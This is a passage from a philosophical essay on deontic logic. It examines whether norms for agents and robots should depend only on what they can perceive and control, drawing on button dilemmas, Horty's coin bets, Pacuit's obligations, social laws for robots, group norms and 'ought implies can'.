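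The number of uniform rules can be small. In the two-room example there are eight states, and *m2* can stay or cross in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If *m2* observes only which room it is in, 2² = 4 rules are uniform. If it also hears the alarm, there are four possible observations and 2⁴ = 16 uniform rules.

### Two buttons

Suppose an agent must switch off a machine by pressing one of two buttons. In state A the left button is safe and the right one starts a fire. In state B it is the other way round. The two states look the same to the agent, and state A holds nine times in ten.

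| Rule | Uniform? | Chance of a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Left in A, right in B | no | 0 |
| Always left | yes | 0.1 |
| Always right | yes | 0.9 |
| Right in A, left in B | no | 1 |

Each state has a safe button, but no uniform rule is always safe. Choosing at random does not help. If the agent presses left with probability *p*, the chance of a fire is 0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), or 0.9 − 0.8*p*, which is lowest when *p* is 1. The agent therefore does best by always pressing left, which starts a fire one time in ten.

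A designer who knows the odds can give the agent the norm "press left". This norm meets the perception condition, and the agent can follow it without knowing the odds. But an obedient agent starts a fire in state B, so a designer who wants to record these failures still needs a system norm against fires.

If we add a third button that is safe in both states, the agent can always press it and never start a fire. The agent can therefore comply with the original outcome norm, "do not start a fire", even though that norm fails the perception condition by permitting the left button in A and forbidding it in B.

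The perception condition is therefore stricter than reliable compliance requires. An agent can comply reliably if, for every observation it might make, some action complies in all the states that fit the observation. The cook who cannot see salmonella can comply in this way, but he has to cook every chicken thoroughly, even those that carry none.

The agent also has to know which action is safe in every case. A cook who knows that heat kills bacteria can work out what to do from a norm about bacteria, but a simple device cannot, so its designer has to give it a rule about temperature and time. Sergot's restriction concerns how the norm is formulated. It is more plausible for the device than for the cook, because an agent that can plan may be able to work out for itself which actions will achieve the outcome a norm requires.

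### Knowing that some action will succeed

With only two buttons, the agent knows that one of them is safe but does not know which. The difference lies in the order of two quantifiers:

> every state that fits the observation has a safe action;
>
> there is a single action that is safe in every state that fits the observation.

The upper statement is true of the two buttons and the lower one is false. The third button makes both true.

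For the same reason, it is not enough that a successful uniform rule exists. When state A holds, "always press left" is uniform and succeeds, so in one sense the agent can switch the machine off safely, but the agent cannot know that this is the rule to follow. To succeed knowingly, the agent needs a single rule that works from every state it cannot rule out.

Sometimes an agent can learn which action works by trial and error. Someone with five keys, one of which opens a door, may not know which key to use, but does know that the rule "try each key in turn" will open the door. With the buttons, the agent can't learn this way because a mistake starts a fire.

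### Horty's hidden coin

The philosopher John Horty devised three bets that raise the same problem for deontic logic. As Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) describe them in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, one agent places a coin on a table and hides it from another, who can bet on heads or tails, or refrain. A correct bet wins €10 and an incorrect one wins nothing. The three differ only in what the bettor gets for refraining.

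Horty's earlier logic belongs to the *stit* ("seeing to it that") family. It ranks the actions open to an agent at a given moment by the value of their possible results. The agent ought to do whatever all the best actions have in common. This works badly when the agent does not know which moment it is in.

| Payment for refraining | What follows in the earlier logic | Why this is unsatisfactory |
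|---|---|---|
| €5 | The bettor knows that it ought to gamble | It may lose a certain €5 |
| €10 | The bettor does not know that it ought to refrain | Refraining is certain to pay as much as a correct bet |
| nothing | The bettor knows that it ought to win | It does not know how to win |

When refraining pays €5, for example, the best action is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. Both bets are gambles, so the bettor can conclude that it ought to gamble even though it doesn't know which bet to place. When refraining pays nothing, the bettor is in much the same position as the agent with two buttons.

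Horty's solution uses *action types*. In stit models an action is a set of possible futures, so betting on heads when the coin shows heads is a different action from betting on heads when it shows tails. Horty treats both as instances of one type, and requires the same types to be available at moments the agent cannot tell apart. Horty and Pacuit use action types to define a sense of ability that depends on knowledge. Roughly, to be able to produce a result in this sense, an agent must have an available type of action that it knows will produce that result.

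Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that this solves the puzzles but object that Horty's models prevent agents from knowing which action they are performing, and that action types make it hard to give the logic an efficient set of axioms. They instead distinguish an *objective* ought, Horty's original, from a *subjective* ought, which is based on comparing how actions would turn out across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart.

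The subjective ought gives better results for the bets. When refraining pays €10, it does at least as well as either bet whichever way the coin lies, and better than a losing bet, so the bettor ought to refrain. When refraining pays nothing, the bettor ought to gamble, but no longer ought to win, since neither bet guarantees winning. When refraining pays €5, each bet does best for one position of the coin and refraining does reasonably well for both, so the comparison does not single out an option.

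The bettor needs probabilities to choose in that last case. If heads has a probability of 0.9, betting on heads is worth €9 on average, more than the €5 from refraining. If the coin is fair, a bet is worth the same as refraining. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), Ramírez Abarca and Broersen develop a logic in which obligations depend on expected utility and on the agent's beliefs, represented by probabilities. Such a logic can also recommend the left button, which a state-by-state comparison cannot.

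Keeping an objective ought alongside the subjective one also affects what ignorance excuses. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen start from the view that doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but that we should excuse them if they do not know how. On this view, a doctor's ignorance makes blame unfair but does not remove the obligation.

### Uma and her neighbour

Pacuit and colleagues take the stronger view for at least one kind of obligation. In their main example, Uma is a physician whose neighbour Sam is ill. Nobody has told her, so they hold that she has no obligation yet to treat him. When Sam's daughter tells her, Uma acquires an obligation to treat him, or perhaps to call an ambulance or a specialist.

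Their models distinguish everything that has happened, the *global history*, from the part an agent has seen, its *local history*. Each complete global history has a value. An action is *good* at some point if all the best ways of continuing from there include it. An agent has a *knowledge-based obligation* to perform an action if only that agent can perform it and the agent knows it is good.

The example uses these values:

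| | Uma treats Sam, or offers to | Uma does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 | 2 |

Offering treatment to a healthy man lowers the value from 2 to 1 because it embarrasses the doctor. Before Ann arrives, Uma's local history is consistent with Sam being ill and with his being well. Treating him is better if he is ill and worse if he is well, so she does not know that it is good and has no knowledge-based obligation to do it. If Uma can rely on Ann to tell the truth, Ann's message rules out the possibility that Sam is well, and treating him is then best in every history Uma still considers possible.

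Knowledge-based obligations automatically match what the agent can perceive. Whether Uma knows something depends only on her local history, so she has the same knowledge-based obligations in any two situations that look the same to her. But Pacuit and colleagues also say that a good action ought to be done even if the agent has no reason to believe so, and they do not treat Sam's illness as morally irrelevant until Uma hears of it. Their logic therefore has one notion of obligation that can be used to evaluate what happened and another that can be used to guide Uma.

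Ann knows that her father is ill and that Uma doesn't know, and she can expect Uma to treat him if told. The best outcomes therefore all include Ann telling Uma, so the definition also obliges Ann to tell her. When one agent cannot perceive a problem, a norm can sometimes guide another agent who can.

Requiring knowledge is demanding, however. The agent with two buttons has no knowledge-based obligation to press left, even with odds of nine to one in its favor, because pressing left is not best in some of the states the agent considers possible. New information also cannot cancel an obligation of this kind. Learning only removes possibilities, so an action that was best in all of them is still best in those that remain.

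Pacuit and colleagues therefore add *default obligations*, which require an action to be best only in the histories the agent considers most plausible. In their example, Uma doesn't know that a patient is allergic to the drug that usually works best, so she has a default obligation to give it. When a nurse tells her about the allergy, she loses that obligation and acquires one to give another drug. If the agent with the buttons regards state B as a remote possibility, it likewise has a default obligation to press left.

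### The duty to find out

Pacuit and colleagues also describe Mary, who is having a heart attack in St. Gibson's hospital. Suppose none of the staff has noticed. By the definition of knowledge-based obligation, nobody is yet obliged to treat her. But Pacuit and colleagues say the hospital "cannot plead ignorance", because it is obliged to be aware of her condition at all times.

They leave this case out of their formal analysis, but they suggest that the hospital must set up procedures to guarantee that a doctor always knows when to treat a patient. Since staff may not share the hospital's values, it also needs rewards and punishments.

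Mary's case is the main objection to tying norms to perception. If agents only have to respond to what they notice, they can avoid their obligations by not looking. For example, if a hospital's only norm were to treat the heart attacks its staff noticed, the staff could comply by switching off the monitors.

The restriction can accommodate the objection if the norms also govern how agents gather information. A hospital can require its staff to connect patients like Mary to a monitor on admission, to leave the monitor on, and to respond when it sounds. Staff can perceive when a patient arrives and when a monitor sounds, and they can do what the norms require. Anyone who switches off a monitor violates a norm immediately, even if no patient falls ill.

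The same approach works for the buttons. Suppose the agent can open a panel beside them to see the wiring. Opening it is the same action in both states, and afterwards the agent can tell the states apart. "Open the panel, then press the button that it shows to be safe" is therefore a uniform rule that never starts a fire. If opening the panel causes a loss *c* and a fire causes a loss *H*, measured in the same units, opening it is worthwhile on average when *c* is less than 0.1*H*, because pressing left without looking starts a fire one time in ten.

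Stating the duty as a duty to *know* something is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)*, gives the example of Jones, a guard at a bank that is being robbed. It seems right that Jones ought to know that the bank is being robbed. But nobody can know something false, so if Jones knows that the bank is being robbed, then it is being robbed. In standard deontic logic, as Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) set it out in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, so Jones's duty to know implies that the bank ought to be being robbed.

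One solution is to make the obligation conditional, so that Jones ought to know about a robbery if there is one. In the conditional logic that Pigozzi and van der Torre describe, this means that Jones knows about the robbery in the best of the situations where one occurs. It does not imply anything about whether a robbery ought to occur. But Jones cannot use the condition as a cue, because he has to start looking for robberies before one occurs.

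Requiring Jones to find out *whether* the bank is being robbed also avoids the paradox, because he can satisfy this duty by learning that it isn't. The duty then applies on nights without a robbery too. To guide Jones, the bank would still need to turn the duty into something like "check the vault cameras every ten minutes", since he might look carefully and be deceived.

It is harder to decide who has a duty to look, and what they should look for. Uma and the hospital staff are equally ignorant, yet most people would not expect Uma to knock on her neighbours' doors every morning to ask whether they are ill. The hospital has accepted Mary as a patient, can monitor her with little effort, and knows that some of its patients will have heart attacks. Grossi et al. (2021) develop a logic of how new information and changed circumstances alter obligations. In their version of the example, Sam is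 also a patient at Uma's practice. This might give Uma a reason to check on him if he missed an appointment, but hardly a reason to visit him every day.

These differences concern what each could have found out, how much effort that would have taken, and what each had undertaken to do. A description of what each observes at the moment of the illness would omit them. Sergot's phrase "can actually sense or perceive" therefore has to include what an agent could learn by taking steps open to it. If it covered only current perception, the restriction would rule out norms that tell agents where to look. Even on the wider reading, the restriction does not settle how much looking a norm should require.

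Norms that require agents to check for problems also leave some failures that nobody present can correct. If a monitor breaks without any sign, the staff may be unable to tell a patient having a heart attack from one who is sleeping. The hospital can make an unnoticed heart attack less likely by requiring staff to test the monitors every morning and visit patients every hour, but a monitor can still break just after the test, and a heart attack can begin just after the visit.

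## What can one agent be told to do when the outcome also depends on others?

With better monitoring, an agent can learn more about the state it is in, but this does not help when the outcome depends on a choice that another agent is making at the same moment. The philosopher Holly Goldman discussed an example in 1976, and John Horty took it up in *Agency and deontic logic* (2001).

Two drivers are heading towards each other on a single-lane road. They have no time to stop or talk, and cars can swerve to only one side of the road. They avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves.

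| | Southbound driver swerves | Southbound driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound driver swerves** | collision | safe |
| **Northbound driver goes straight** | safe | collision |

Whatever either the northbound or the southbound driver does, the other's choice determines whether they collide. So neither driver can ensure a safe outcome alone, but together they can do so in two ways.

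If the pair has a duty to avoid a collision, it does not follow that each driver has a duty to do his part. The northbound driver's part is to swerve in one safe combination and to go straight in the other, so the pair's duty does not determine what he should do. Horty's ranking of actions leads to the same conclusion. Neither action is at least as good as the other under both of the southbound driver's choices, so it is not true that the northbound driver ought to swerve, or that he ought to go straight.

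If two drivers both swerve and crash, it is easy to criticise both, since each would have avoided the collision by going straight, given what the other did. But they would also have crashed if both had gone straight. Pigozzi and van der Torre list this example together with moral luck as a single challenge for deontic logic. A norm that requires the northbound driver to avoid a collision also fails Sergot's "absence of moral luck" condition, because whether swerving complies with the norm depends on what the other driver does.

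A designer can solve the problem by telling the northbound driver to swerve and the southbound driver to go straight. Each driver can comply regardless of what the other does, and they are safe if both comply. The opposite assignment works equally well, so neither follows from the group's duty, and somebody has to choose between them.

The drivers have to act differently, so a rule that tells every driver to swerve, or every driver to go straight, guarantees a crash. If each driver instead swerves independently with probability *p*, they avoid a collision with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. But "swerve if you are heading north" is a single rule for all drivers, and anyone who knows which way he is going can follow it.

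### Predicting the other driver

Without such a rule, a driver may still have some idea of what the other will do. Suppose the southbound driver swerves with probability *q*. The northbound driver then avoids a collision with probability *q* if he goes straight and 1 − *q* if he swerves. If *q* is 0.8, he should go straight. The prediction doesn't help him only if *q* is exactly one half, because both actions are then equally likely to avoid a collision.

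Sergot argues that an outcome norm cannot be meaningful for an individual agent because the agent cannot predict how the others will act. If he means that the agent cannot be certain, the premise is plausible but the conclusion doesn't follow. A driver who puts *q* at 0.8 can use the norm "avoid a collision" to choose what to do, even though the norm fails the "absence of moral luck" condition. If he means that the agent has no idea which action is more likely to succeed, the conclusion does follow in this case. But that is a much stronger assumption, which may hold for a simple device with no model of other agents but seldom holds for a driver who can see the other car start to drift to one side.

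Predictions can also mislead when both drivers rely on them. Suppose each thinks the other will swerve with probability 0.8, so both go straight and they crash. Each chose sensibly given his prediction, but both predictions were badly wrong. For both to be right, one driver has to expect the other to swerve while the other expects him to go straight, or both have to expect even odds, which doesn't help either of them choose. So a driver needs to know something about what the other expects him to do.

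Drivers can learn through communication what others are likely to do, and Sergot allows that this might change his argument. Suppose drivers flash their headlights to announce that they will swerve, and 95 per cent of those who flash do swerve. A driver who sees the signal should go straight, and the norm "go straight if the oncoming driver flashes" refers only to something he can see and something he can do. However, if both drivers flash at the same moment, the signals don't settle who should swerve. The drivers would need a rule about who should flash, and they could use such a rule to decide who should swerve without flashing at all.

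### Social laws

Computer scientists have studied such rules as *social laws*. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) mention a plan to put about a hundred mobile robots in a building at Stanford, with different members of the department programming them. A single programmer for all the robots would have to foresee every interaction between them, and might have to reprogram them whenever a new one arrived. If the robots resolved each conflict as it arose, they might have to negotiate at every step, or might overload a central controller with requests.

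Shoham and Tennenholtz propose a compromise in which each robot's programmer obeys a few laws, such as "keep to the right of the path". Each law limits the programmer's options but lets him rely on how the other robots will behave. Sergot assumes that agents cannot predict one another and asks which norms they can still follow, whereas Shoham and Tennenholtz use norms to make the agents more predictable.

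They also anticipated part of Sergot's restriction. They write, "Any system of laws must assume certain capabilities on the part of agents," and give the example of a ban on leaving garbage in public places, which assumes that people can recognise both garbage and public places. They then design traffic laws for robots with different abilities.

The robots move between neighbouring squares on an *n* by *n* grid, normally taking one unit of time per move. Each robot receives destinations at unpredictable times, and two robots on the same square count as a collision.

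The first law is for robots that cannot sense one another. All of them must keep moving along one closed route that passes through every square. Since they move in step around the same loop, no robot catches up with another. Every robot eventually reaches its destination, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot whose destination is the square just behind it needs 9,999 steps.

The second law is for robots that can detect others up to one square away. It divides the grid into blocks separated by one-way streets. The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. More complicated rules apply inside the blocks. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that this law prevents all collisions. They also show that when there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot *t* units of time takes roughly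 *t* + 2*n*. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes about three times as long as on an empty grid.

Another of their laws saves time without requiring any sensing. It lets a robot reach any destination within 4*n* units of time, or 400 on the 100 by 100 grid. Each robot travels from a square next to the bottom right corner to the top left corner, choosing any shortest route that stays out of the top row until the end. It then returns along the top row and down the right-hand column.

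This works because every step up or to the left brings a robot one step closer to the top left corner. The robots set out at different times, so no two are ever equally far from that corner, and they cannot be on the same square. Each robot can choose its route without knowing the others' routes. The main disadvantage is that a robot with several destinations may need several rounds to visit them all.

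Under these three laws, each robot follows rules about where and when to move, and doesn't have to work out whether it is about to collide with another. The designer uses the ban on collisions to decide whether those rules are good enough. In Sergot's terms, the ban is a system norm and the traffic rules are agent-specific norms.

### How hard is it to find a good law?

Shoham and Tennenholtz also give a general definition of a good social law. A law is a set of constraints, each forbidding an action under a certain condition. The designer picks out some states as *focal states*, which agents may need to move between. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent in the first has a legal plan that is certain to take it to the second, whatever the other agents do within the law.

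A ban on all movement would prevent collisions but would not be useful, because no robot could reach its destination. With no law at all, robots would have more plans to choose from but could not rely on any of them, since other robots might get in the way. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) look for useful laws that constrain agents as little as possible, so that agents can adapt when their goals or abilities change. On the single-lane road, the law cannot leave either driver a choice without risking a crash.

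Finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is an *NP-complete* problem. Roughly, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the problem is NP-complete by translating a well-known logical puzzle into a problem about laws. The puzzle is to choose truth values for variables such as *x*, *y* and *z* that satisfy every clause in a long list, where a typical clause is "*x* or *y* or not *z*".

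In the translation, each clause becomes a step that the agent must take. For the clause "*x* or *y* or not *z*", the agent has three actions that might complete the step, one each for *x*, *y* and "not *z*". The action for *x* works only if the law forbids the action for "not *x*", and likewise for the others. Any law that lets the agent complete every step therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, so a quick way to find useful laws would also be a quick way to solve all such puzzles.

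This result gives some support to Sergot's view that designers cannot practically provide for every combination of actions in advance. But it concerns the hardest cases, and a designer has to solve the problem only once, before the robots start work. Shoham and Tennenholtz also show that a computer can find a useful law in a reasonable time if a robot's state consists of a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a handful of laws affect each component. For example, traffic laws affect the robot's location, but a law about shutting windows does not. Shoham and Tennenholtz add that nobody has to simulate individual drivers' journeys to see that keeping to the right is useful.

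The more serious limitation is that all these guarantees assume every agent obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if different designers build the agents, obeying some of the laws might be irrational. For instance, the first traffic law requires even robots with nothing to do to keep moving, which uses energy. An owner might prefer to let an idle robot rest, and the robot behind would then run into it. Sergot complains that work on social laws has paid little serious attention to what happens when agents disobey, although Shoham and Tennenholtz raise the question at the end of their paper.

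The rule that northbound drivers swerve is more robust to disobedience. If the southbound driver obeys it nine times in ten, the northbound driver avoids a collision nine times in ten by obeying it too. Obeying remains the better choice for both drivers as long as each thinks the other will more likely than not obey.

### Norms addressed to groups

The traffic laws specify what each robot must do, but often an authority gives a norm to a whole group and leaves its members to work out who should do what. In *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2016) distinguish the *addressees* of such a norm from the *actors*, who have to carry it out, and the *responsibles*, who must make sure it is carried out and may face sanctions if it isn't.

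A norm's addressee, the actor who carries it out, and the party responsible for it can be different. If the law requires children under 16 to attend school, the children are the addressees and the actors, but their parents are responsible. If a removal company contracts to move a house's contents, including a piano it cannot move itself, the company is the addressee and is responsible, but the subcontractor that moves the piano is the actor.

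What a member needs to know in order to do his part depends on how many members have to act:

| Group norm | Who must act | Can one member secure the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| The project team must file a report within 48 hours of a meeting | at least one member | yes |
| Two people must lift a table together | both | no |
| Two drivers must avoid a collision on a single-lane road | exactly one | no |

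The first two examples come from Aldewereld and colleagues. A team member who doesn't know whether anyone has filed the report can simply file it, because a second copy does little harm and the main danger is that everybody leaves it to somebody else. The two people lifting the table need to act at the same time, so it helps if one of them counts to three. The drivers need to know who is supposed to swerve, which counting to three would not tell them.

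Aldewereld and colleagues classify group norms by who acts and who takes the blame. Either role can fall to every member individually, a representative, or the group as a whole, which gives nine combinations. When a programme committee reviews papers, each member must return his own reviews and is to blame if he doesn't. When a meeting must have public minutes, the secretary takes them, but the chairman is responsible for making sure they are correct. A child who has broken a flowerpot must confess, or the whole class will miss its morning break.

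The flowerpot norm can guide the child who broke the pot, since he knows what he did and can own up. But it gives little guidance to classmates who don't know who did it, although they will share the punishment. Sergot's restriction therefore applies most naturally to the actors. It does not settle whether punishing the classmates is fair.

Responsible people may still need guidance of their own. According to Aldewereld and colleagues, they have to ensure that the actors do what they are supposed to do. But "ensure that your child attends school" also requires an outcome that depends on somebody else. Parents can take a child to the school gate and ask the teachers about absences, but they cannot control everything the child does afterwards. Making the parents responsible does not remove the original problem, but it gives the norm to people who may have more influence over the outcome.

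### Two robots at a door

Agents can also affect the same outcome without knowing that the others exist. In his chapter in the volume edited by Artikis and colleagues, Sergot imagines two blind robots pushing against the same spring-loaded door. Either robot is strong enough to keep the door shut, and neither can detect the other. He uses the example to explain two senses in which an agent *x* can bring about φ, which here stands for the door's staying shut:

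> E*ₓ*φ = [x]φ and not [alt]φ
>
> E⁺*ₓ*φ = [x]φ and not [\x]φ

In both senses, *x*'s action must guarantee φ. The weaker sense, E*ₓ*, adds only that φ was not inevitable. The stronger sense, E⁺*ₓ*, expresses sole responsibility, so the other agents' actions must not have guaranteed φ by themselves.

| Who pushes | Who keeps the door shut in the weaker sense | Who keeps it shut in the stronger sense |
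|---|---|---|
| both robots | both | neither |
| only *x* | *x* | *x* |
| only *y* | *y* | *y* |
| neither robot | neither (the door springs open) | neither |

Several agents can thus be responsible for one result in the weaker sense, but at most one can be in the stronger sense. If *y*'s action also guarantees φ, then the actions of agents other than *x* guarantee it, and *x* fails the second requirement.

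The single-lane road raises the opposite difficulty. If both drivers swerve, their actions together guarantee a collision, but neither action guarantees it alone, so neither driver brings it about in either sense. The drivers bring it about as a pair, which Sergot's language can express because it also allows a group to take the place of *x*. *Norms, Action and Agency in Multi-agent Systems* (Sergot, 2010) describes groups that bring something about "collectively, though perhaps inadvertently".

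Sergot calls this kind of agency "unwitting", meaning that agents may act inadvertently or be unaware of one another. Norms for such agents need not require awareness either, since each robot can follow the norm "push" without knowing about the other. Either robot can even be sure of meeting the outcome norm "the door must stay shut", provided it can work out that pushing keeps the door shut. The outcome norm fails the "absence of moral luck" condition, because a robot that does nothing complies if the other robot happens to push.

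Neither robot knows about the other, so both push when one would be enough. But telling them about each other could make matters worse. Suppose pushing lowers a robot's utility by *e*, an open door lowers it by *L*, and the robot thinks the other is pushing with probability *q*. Its expected utility is then higher if it stops pushing when (1 − *q*)*L* is less than *e*. If both robots are confident enough that the other is pushing, both stop and the door springs open. To save effort safely, they need a rule about which one should keep pushing.

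Sergot also uses his operators to analyse the excuse "the others made me do it". The weakest version is that *x* brought about the result but was not solely responsible. This is true when both robots push, and in that case the door would have stayed shut without *x*. The strongest version is that some other agent brought it about that *x* brought about the result. This is false of the robots, because *x* could have stopped pushing whatever *y* did.

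The strongest version does apply to *f1* in the two-room example when *m2* takes the narrow door first, because *m2* then makes *f1* violate the recovery rule.

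## Does "ought implies can" support the restriction?

When *m2* takes the narrow door first, *f1* cannot do what the recovery rule requires. Sergot counts this as a violation but does not think it makes the rule badly designed. A philosopher who accepts "ought implies can", however, would say that *f1* had no obligation to cross. One common defence of this principle is that obligations must be able to guide action. If that defence works, it might support Sergot's restriction too. A norm about something an agent can't perceive or control would then create no obligation for that agent.

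### The guidance argument

Hughes (2018), in *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle ‘Ought-Implies-Can’*, complains that philosophers usually state this defence too casually to show how it works. In a companion paper, *Guidance, Obligations, and Ability*, he argues that it is plausible only if it takes a particular three-step form. In outline, it has two premises and a conclusion:

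1. If an agent has a moral obligation to do something, that obligation can guide the agent.
2. If the agent cannot do it, an obligation to do it cannot guide the agent.
3. So if the agent cannot do it, the agent has no obligation to do it.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) quotes an example from R. M. Hare that seems to support the second premise. A gale is driving a sailor onto the French shore, and he can obviously do nothing about it. He cannot sensibly ask himself "Shall I land in France?" as a question about what to do.

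The example works because the sailor knows he has no choice. *f1* does not know that *m2* will be in the doorway, so the rule and the alarm give *f1* a reason to head for the door. The rule guides *f1*'s choice even though *f1* will fail to comply with it.

A defender could reply that the rule guides *f1* only in trying to cross. Hughes illustrates the difference between trying and doing with someone who knows he can't lift a boulder but decides to try, to show a friend that it can't be done. He deliberates about trying, but it would be irrational for him to deliberate about lifting it. The reply is less convincing for *f1*, which has no reason to treat crossing and trying to cross as different options until it finds the door blocked.

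An obligation may guide even someone who knows he cannot fulfil it. Suppose a man owes a friend £100 by Friday and has only £60. Because he owes £100, he may decide to pay the £60 and ask for more time. A defender of the second premise would say that a different obligation now guides him, the obligation to pay what he can. But he would not know what to pay towards, or why, without thinking about the full debt.

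### Obligations that an agent cannot detect

In the paper on luminosity, Hughes attacks the first premise. His example is Asha, who has an obligation to give her patient morphine if he is in extreme pain. An obligation can guide her only if she knows about it, so the premise requires that she be in a position to know about this obligation whenever she has it. Timothy Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if, whenever it holds, the person is in a position to know that it does. He argues that only trivial conditions are luminous.

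Suppose the patient's pain eases slowly over a morning, from 10 to 0 on a scale where 8 or more counts as extreme. Divide the morning into moments *t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, so close together that Asha cannot detect any change from one to the next. The argument shows that two assumptions conflict:

> Luminosity: whenever the pain is extreme, Asha is in a position to know that it is.
>
> Margin for error: if Asha is in a position to know at one moment that the pain is extreme, it is still extreme at the next moment.

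The reason for the second assumption is that a lucky true belief is not knowledge. If the pain stopped being extreme a moment later, Asha would still believe it was extreme, with almost the same confidence, and would be wrong, so her belief a moment earlier was true only by luck.

The pain is extreme at *t*₀. The first assumption implies that Asha is in a position to know this, and the second then implies that the pain is extreme at *t*₁. The same two steps show that it is extreme at *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on up to *t*ₙ, when the patient has no pain. One assumption must be false, and Hughes follows Williamson in rejecting luminosity. So at some moments Asha has the obligation but is not in a position to know it. If she can judge pain only to within half a point, for example, this happens when the pain is between 8 and 8.5.

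Some critics object that Williamson's argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. That paradox depends on the vagueness of "heap", but Hughes replies that Williamson's argument works equally well for conditions with a sharp boundary, such as a pain score of 8.

If Asha can have an obligation that cannot guide her, the first premise is false. Hughes considers the objection that her problem is ignorance, whereas the principle concerns inability. He answers that an agent who doesn't know about an obligation can't be guided by it, so the need for guidance is no reason to require that the agent be able to fulfil it. A defender could claim only that "ought" implies "can" whenever the agent knows about the obligation. But philosophers rely on the principle in debates about free will and moral dilemmas, where it has to hold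 in every case.

Asha might also give the morphine to be safe, without knowing that she is obliged to. Hughes says that her belief that she *might* be obliged then guides her, rather than the obligation itself. This distinction matters less to someone who writes norms. Hughes discusses Asha's obligation on a particular occasion, but Sergot's restriction concerns the general norm "give morphine if the patient is in extreme pain". This norm can help Asha choose even when she is unsure whether it applies.

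Williamson's argument is still a problem for a strict version of the restriction. Suppose a norm had to prescribe the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. Asha cannot tell any moment of the morning from the next, so the norm would have to prescribe the same action at *t*₀ and *t*₁, at *t*₁ and *t*₂, and so on, which would leave only "always give morphine" and "never give morphine".

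The perception condition avoids this result because it treats each observation as an exact value. This works for a device whose sensor reports whole numbers, since the device can respond differently to a 7 and an 8. Asha's impressions are less distinct, so she can apply a norm correctly most of the time at best. Whoever writes the norm can choose which mistakes she makes. If she gives morphine whenever the pain seems to be at least 7.5, and her judgement is accurate to within half a point, every patient in extreme pain gets it, along with some whose pain is slightly milder.

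### Is ignorance a kind of inability?

"Ought implies can" would support the perception part of the restriction more directly if agents were unable to do what they do not know how to do. Frances Howard-Snyder defends this idea with an example that Andrić (2016) examines. Suppose a chess novice plays Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, and loses. Some series of moves would have beaten him, and she was physically able to make each of them, but she did not know which moves they were. Howard-Snyder says that she could not have beaten him.

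She argues against objective consequentialism, the view that people ought always to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Working out which choices will have the best consequences is usually even harder than beating Karpov. So if the novice can't beat Karpov, people often can't produce the best consequences. "Ought implies can" then entails that they have no obligation to do so, and objective consequentialism is false.

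Erik Carlson objects that the novice can beat Karpov. He compares the novice to someone facing a safe without knowing its combination, 448-961-5237. The person can dial those digits, and dialling them would open the safe, so in one sense the person can open it. Howard-Snyder thinks this is the wrong sense of "can" for moral purposes. On her account, people can do something only if they would be very likely to succeed if they tried. Someone with one attempt at the safe has a one in ten billion chance of opening it.

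Andrić sides with Howard-Snyder on this point. He borrows an example from Eric Wiland to show that Carlson's sense of "can" gives people too many abilities. In that sense, you can write an article explaining how to cure AIDS, because you can type any sequence of letters. If you could write it, you would surely have a duty to do so, but nobody thinks you have this duty.

Carlson's other objection distinguishes a type of action from the properties of a particular action. Dialling 448-961-5237 has the property of producing the best consequences, and the person can dial that number. So objective consequentialism can require the person to dial it without requiring an action of the type "producing the best consequences". Andrić thinks Carlson leaves it unclear what the duty is, but he develops a similar answer. In his view, objective consequentialism states what makes an action obligatory, and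 this criterion is not itself one of the agent's duties. The novice's duty is to play e2–e4 and then the other winning moves, all of which she can make. Andrić therefore concludes that Howard-Snyder's argument fails even though ignorance can make people unable to do things.

His defence makes objective consequentialism compatible with "ought implies can", but it does not help the novice choose her moves. She could play e2–e4 if somebody told her to, but she has no way to find out that this is her duty. The agent with two buttons is in the same position. It can press either button, so a norm that requires left in state A and right in state B never requires an act it cannot perform. The norm therefore satisfies "ought implies can", although the perception condition rules it out.

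### Reading knowledge into "can"

One way to strengthen the principle is to say that people can do something only if they know enough to do it. Väyrynen considers this proposal with another example of a locked safe. A bomb will kill millions unless someone opens the safe and presses the green button inside. If "can" means only physical ability and opportunity, a person who has no way to learn the combination can still dial it, and so may have a duty to open the safe. On this reading, the principle doesn't explain why a moral theory should offer guidance.

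If "can" instead implied "knows how to", ignorance would remove too many duties, because people sometimes ought to know better. In Väyrynen's example, even people with little experience of pets ought to know not to dry a puppy in a microwave.

A weaker requirement is that the agent *could* know how. "Could know" might refer to what the agent could know in principle, what someone with the best possible human mind could know, or what a conscientious person of ordinary ability could know, and each reading gives people different duties. Väyrynen argues that choosing between them is a moral decision, which the meaning of "ought" cannot settle. He concludes that no version of the principle both explains the value of guidance and is true simply because of what the words mean.

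He instead explains the value of guidance by appealing to autonomy and fairness. Someone who accepts a moral theory has ideals that she wants to act on. If the theory gives her no reliable way to find the right actions, she will live up to them only by luck, and so she does not really govern herself by her ideals.

Fairness explains why a theory should help everyone of ordinary ability, not just a gifted few. Väyrynen argues that everybody should have the opportunity to lead a successful moral life. Excusing people when they fail isn't enough, because a life full of excused wrongdoing is hardly successful. The guidance need not be equally good for everyone. A swimming test can be fair even if some pupils find it easier than others, as long as everyone can do well enough to pass.

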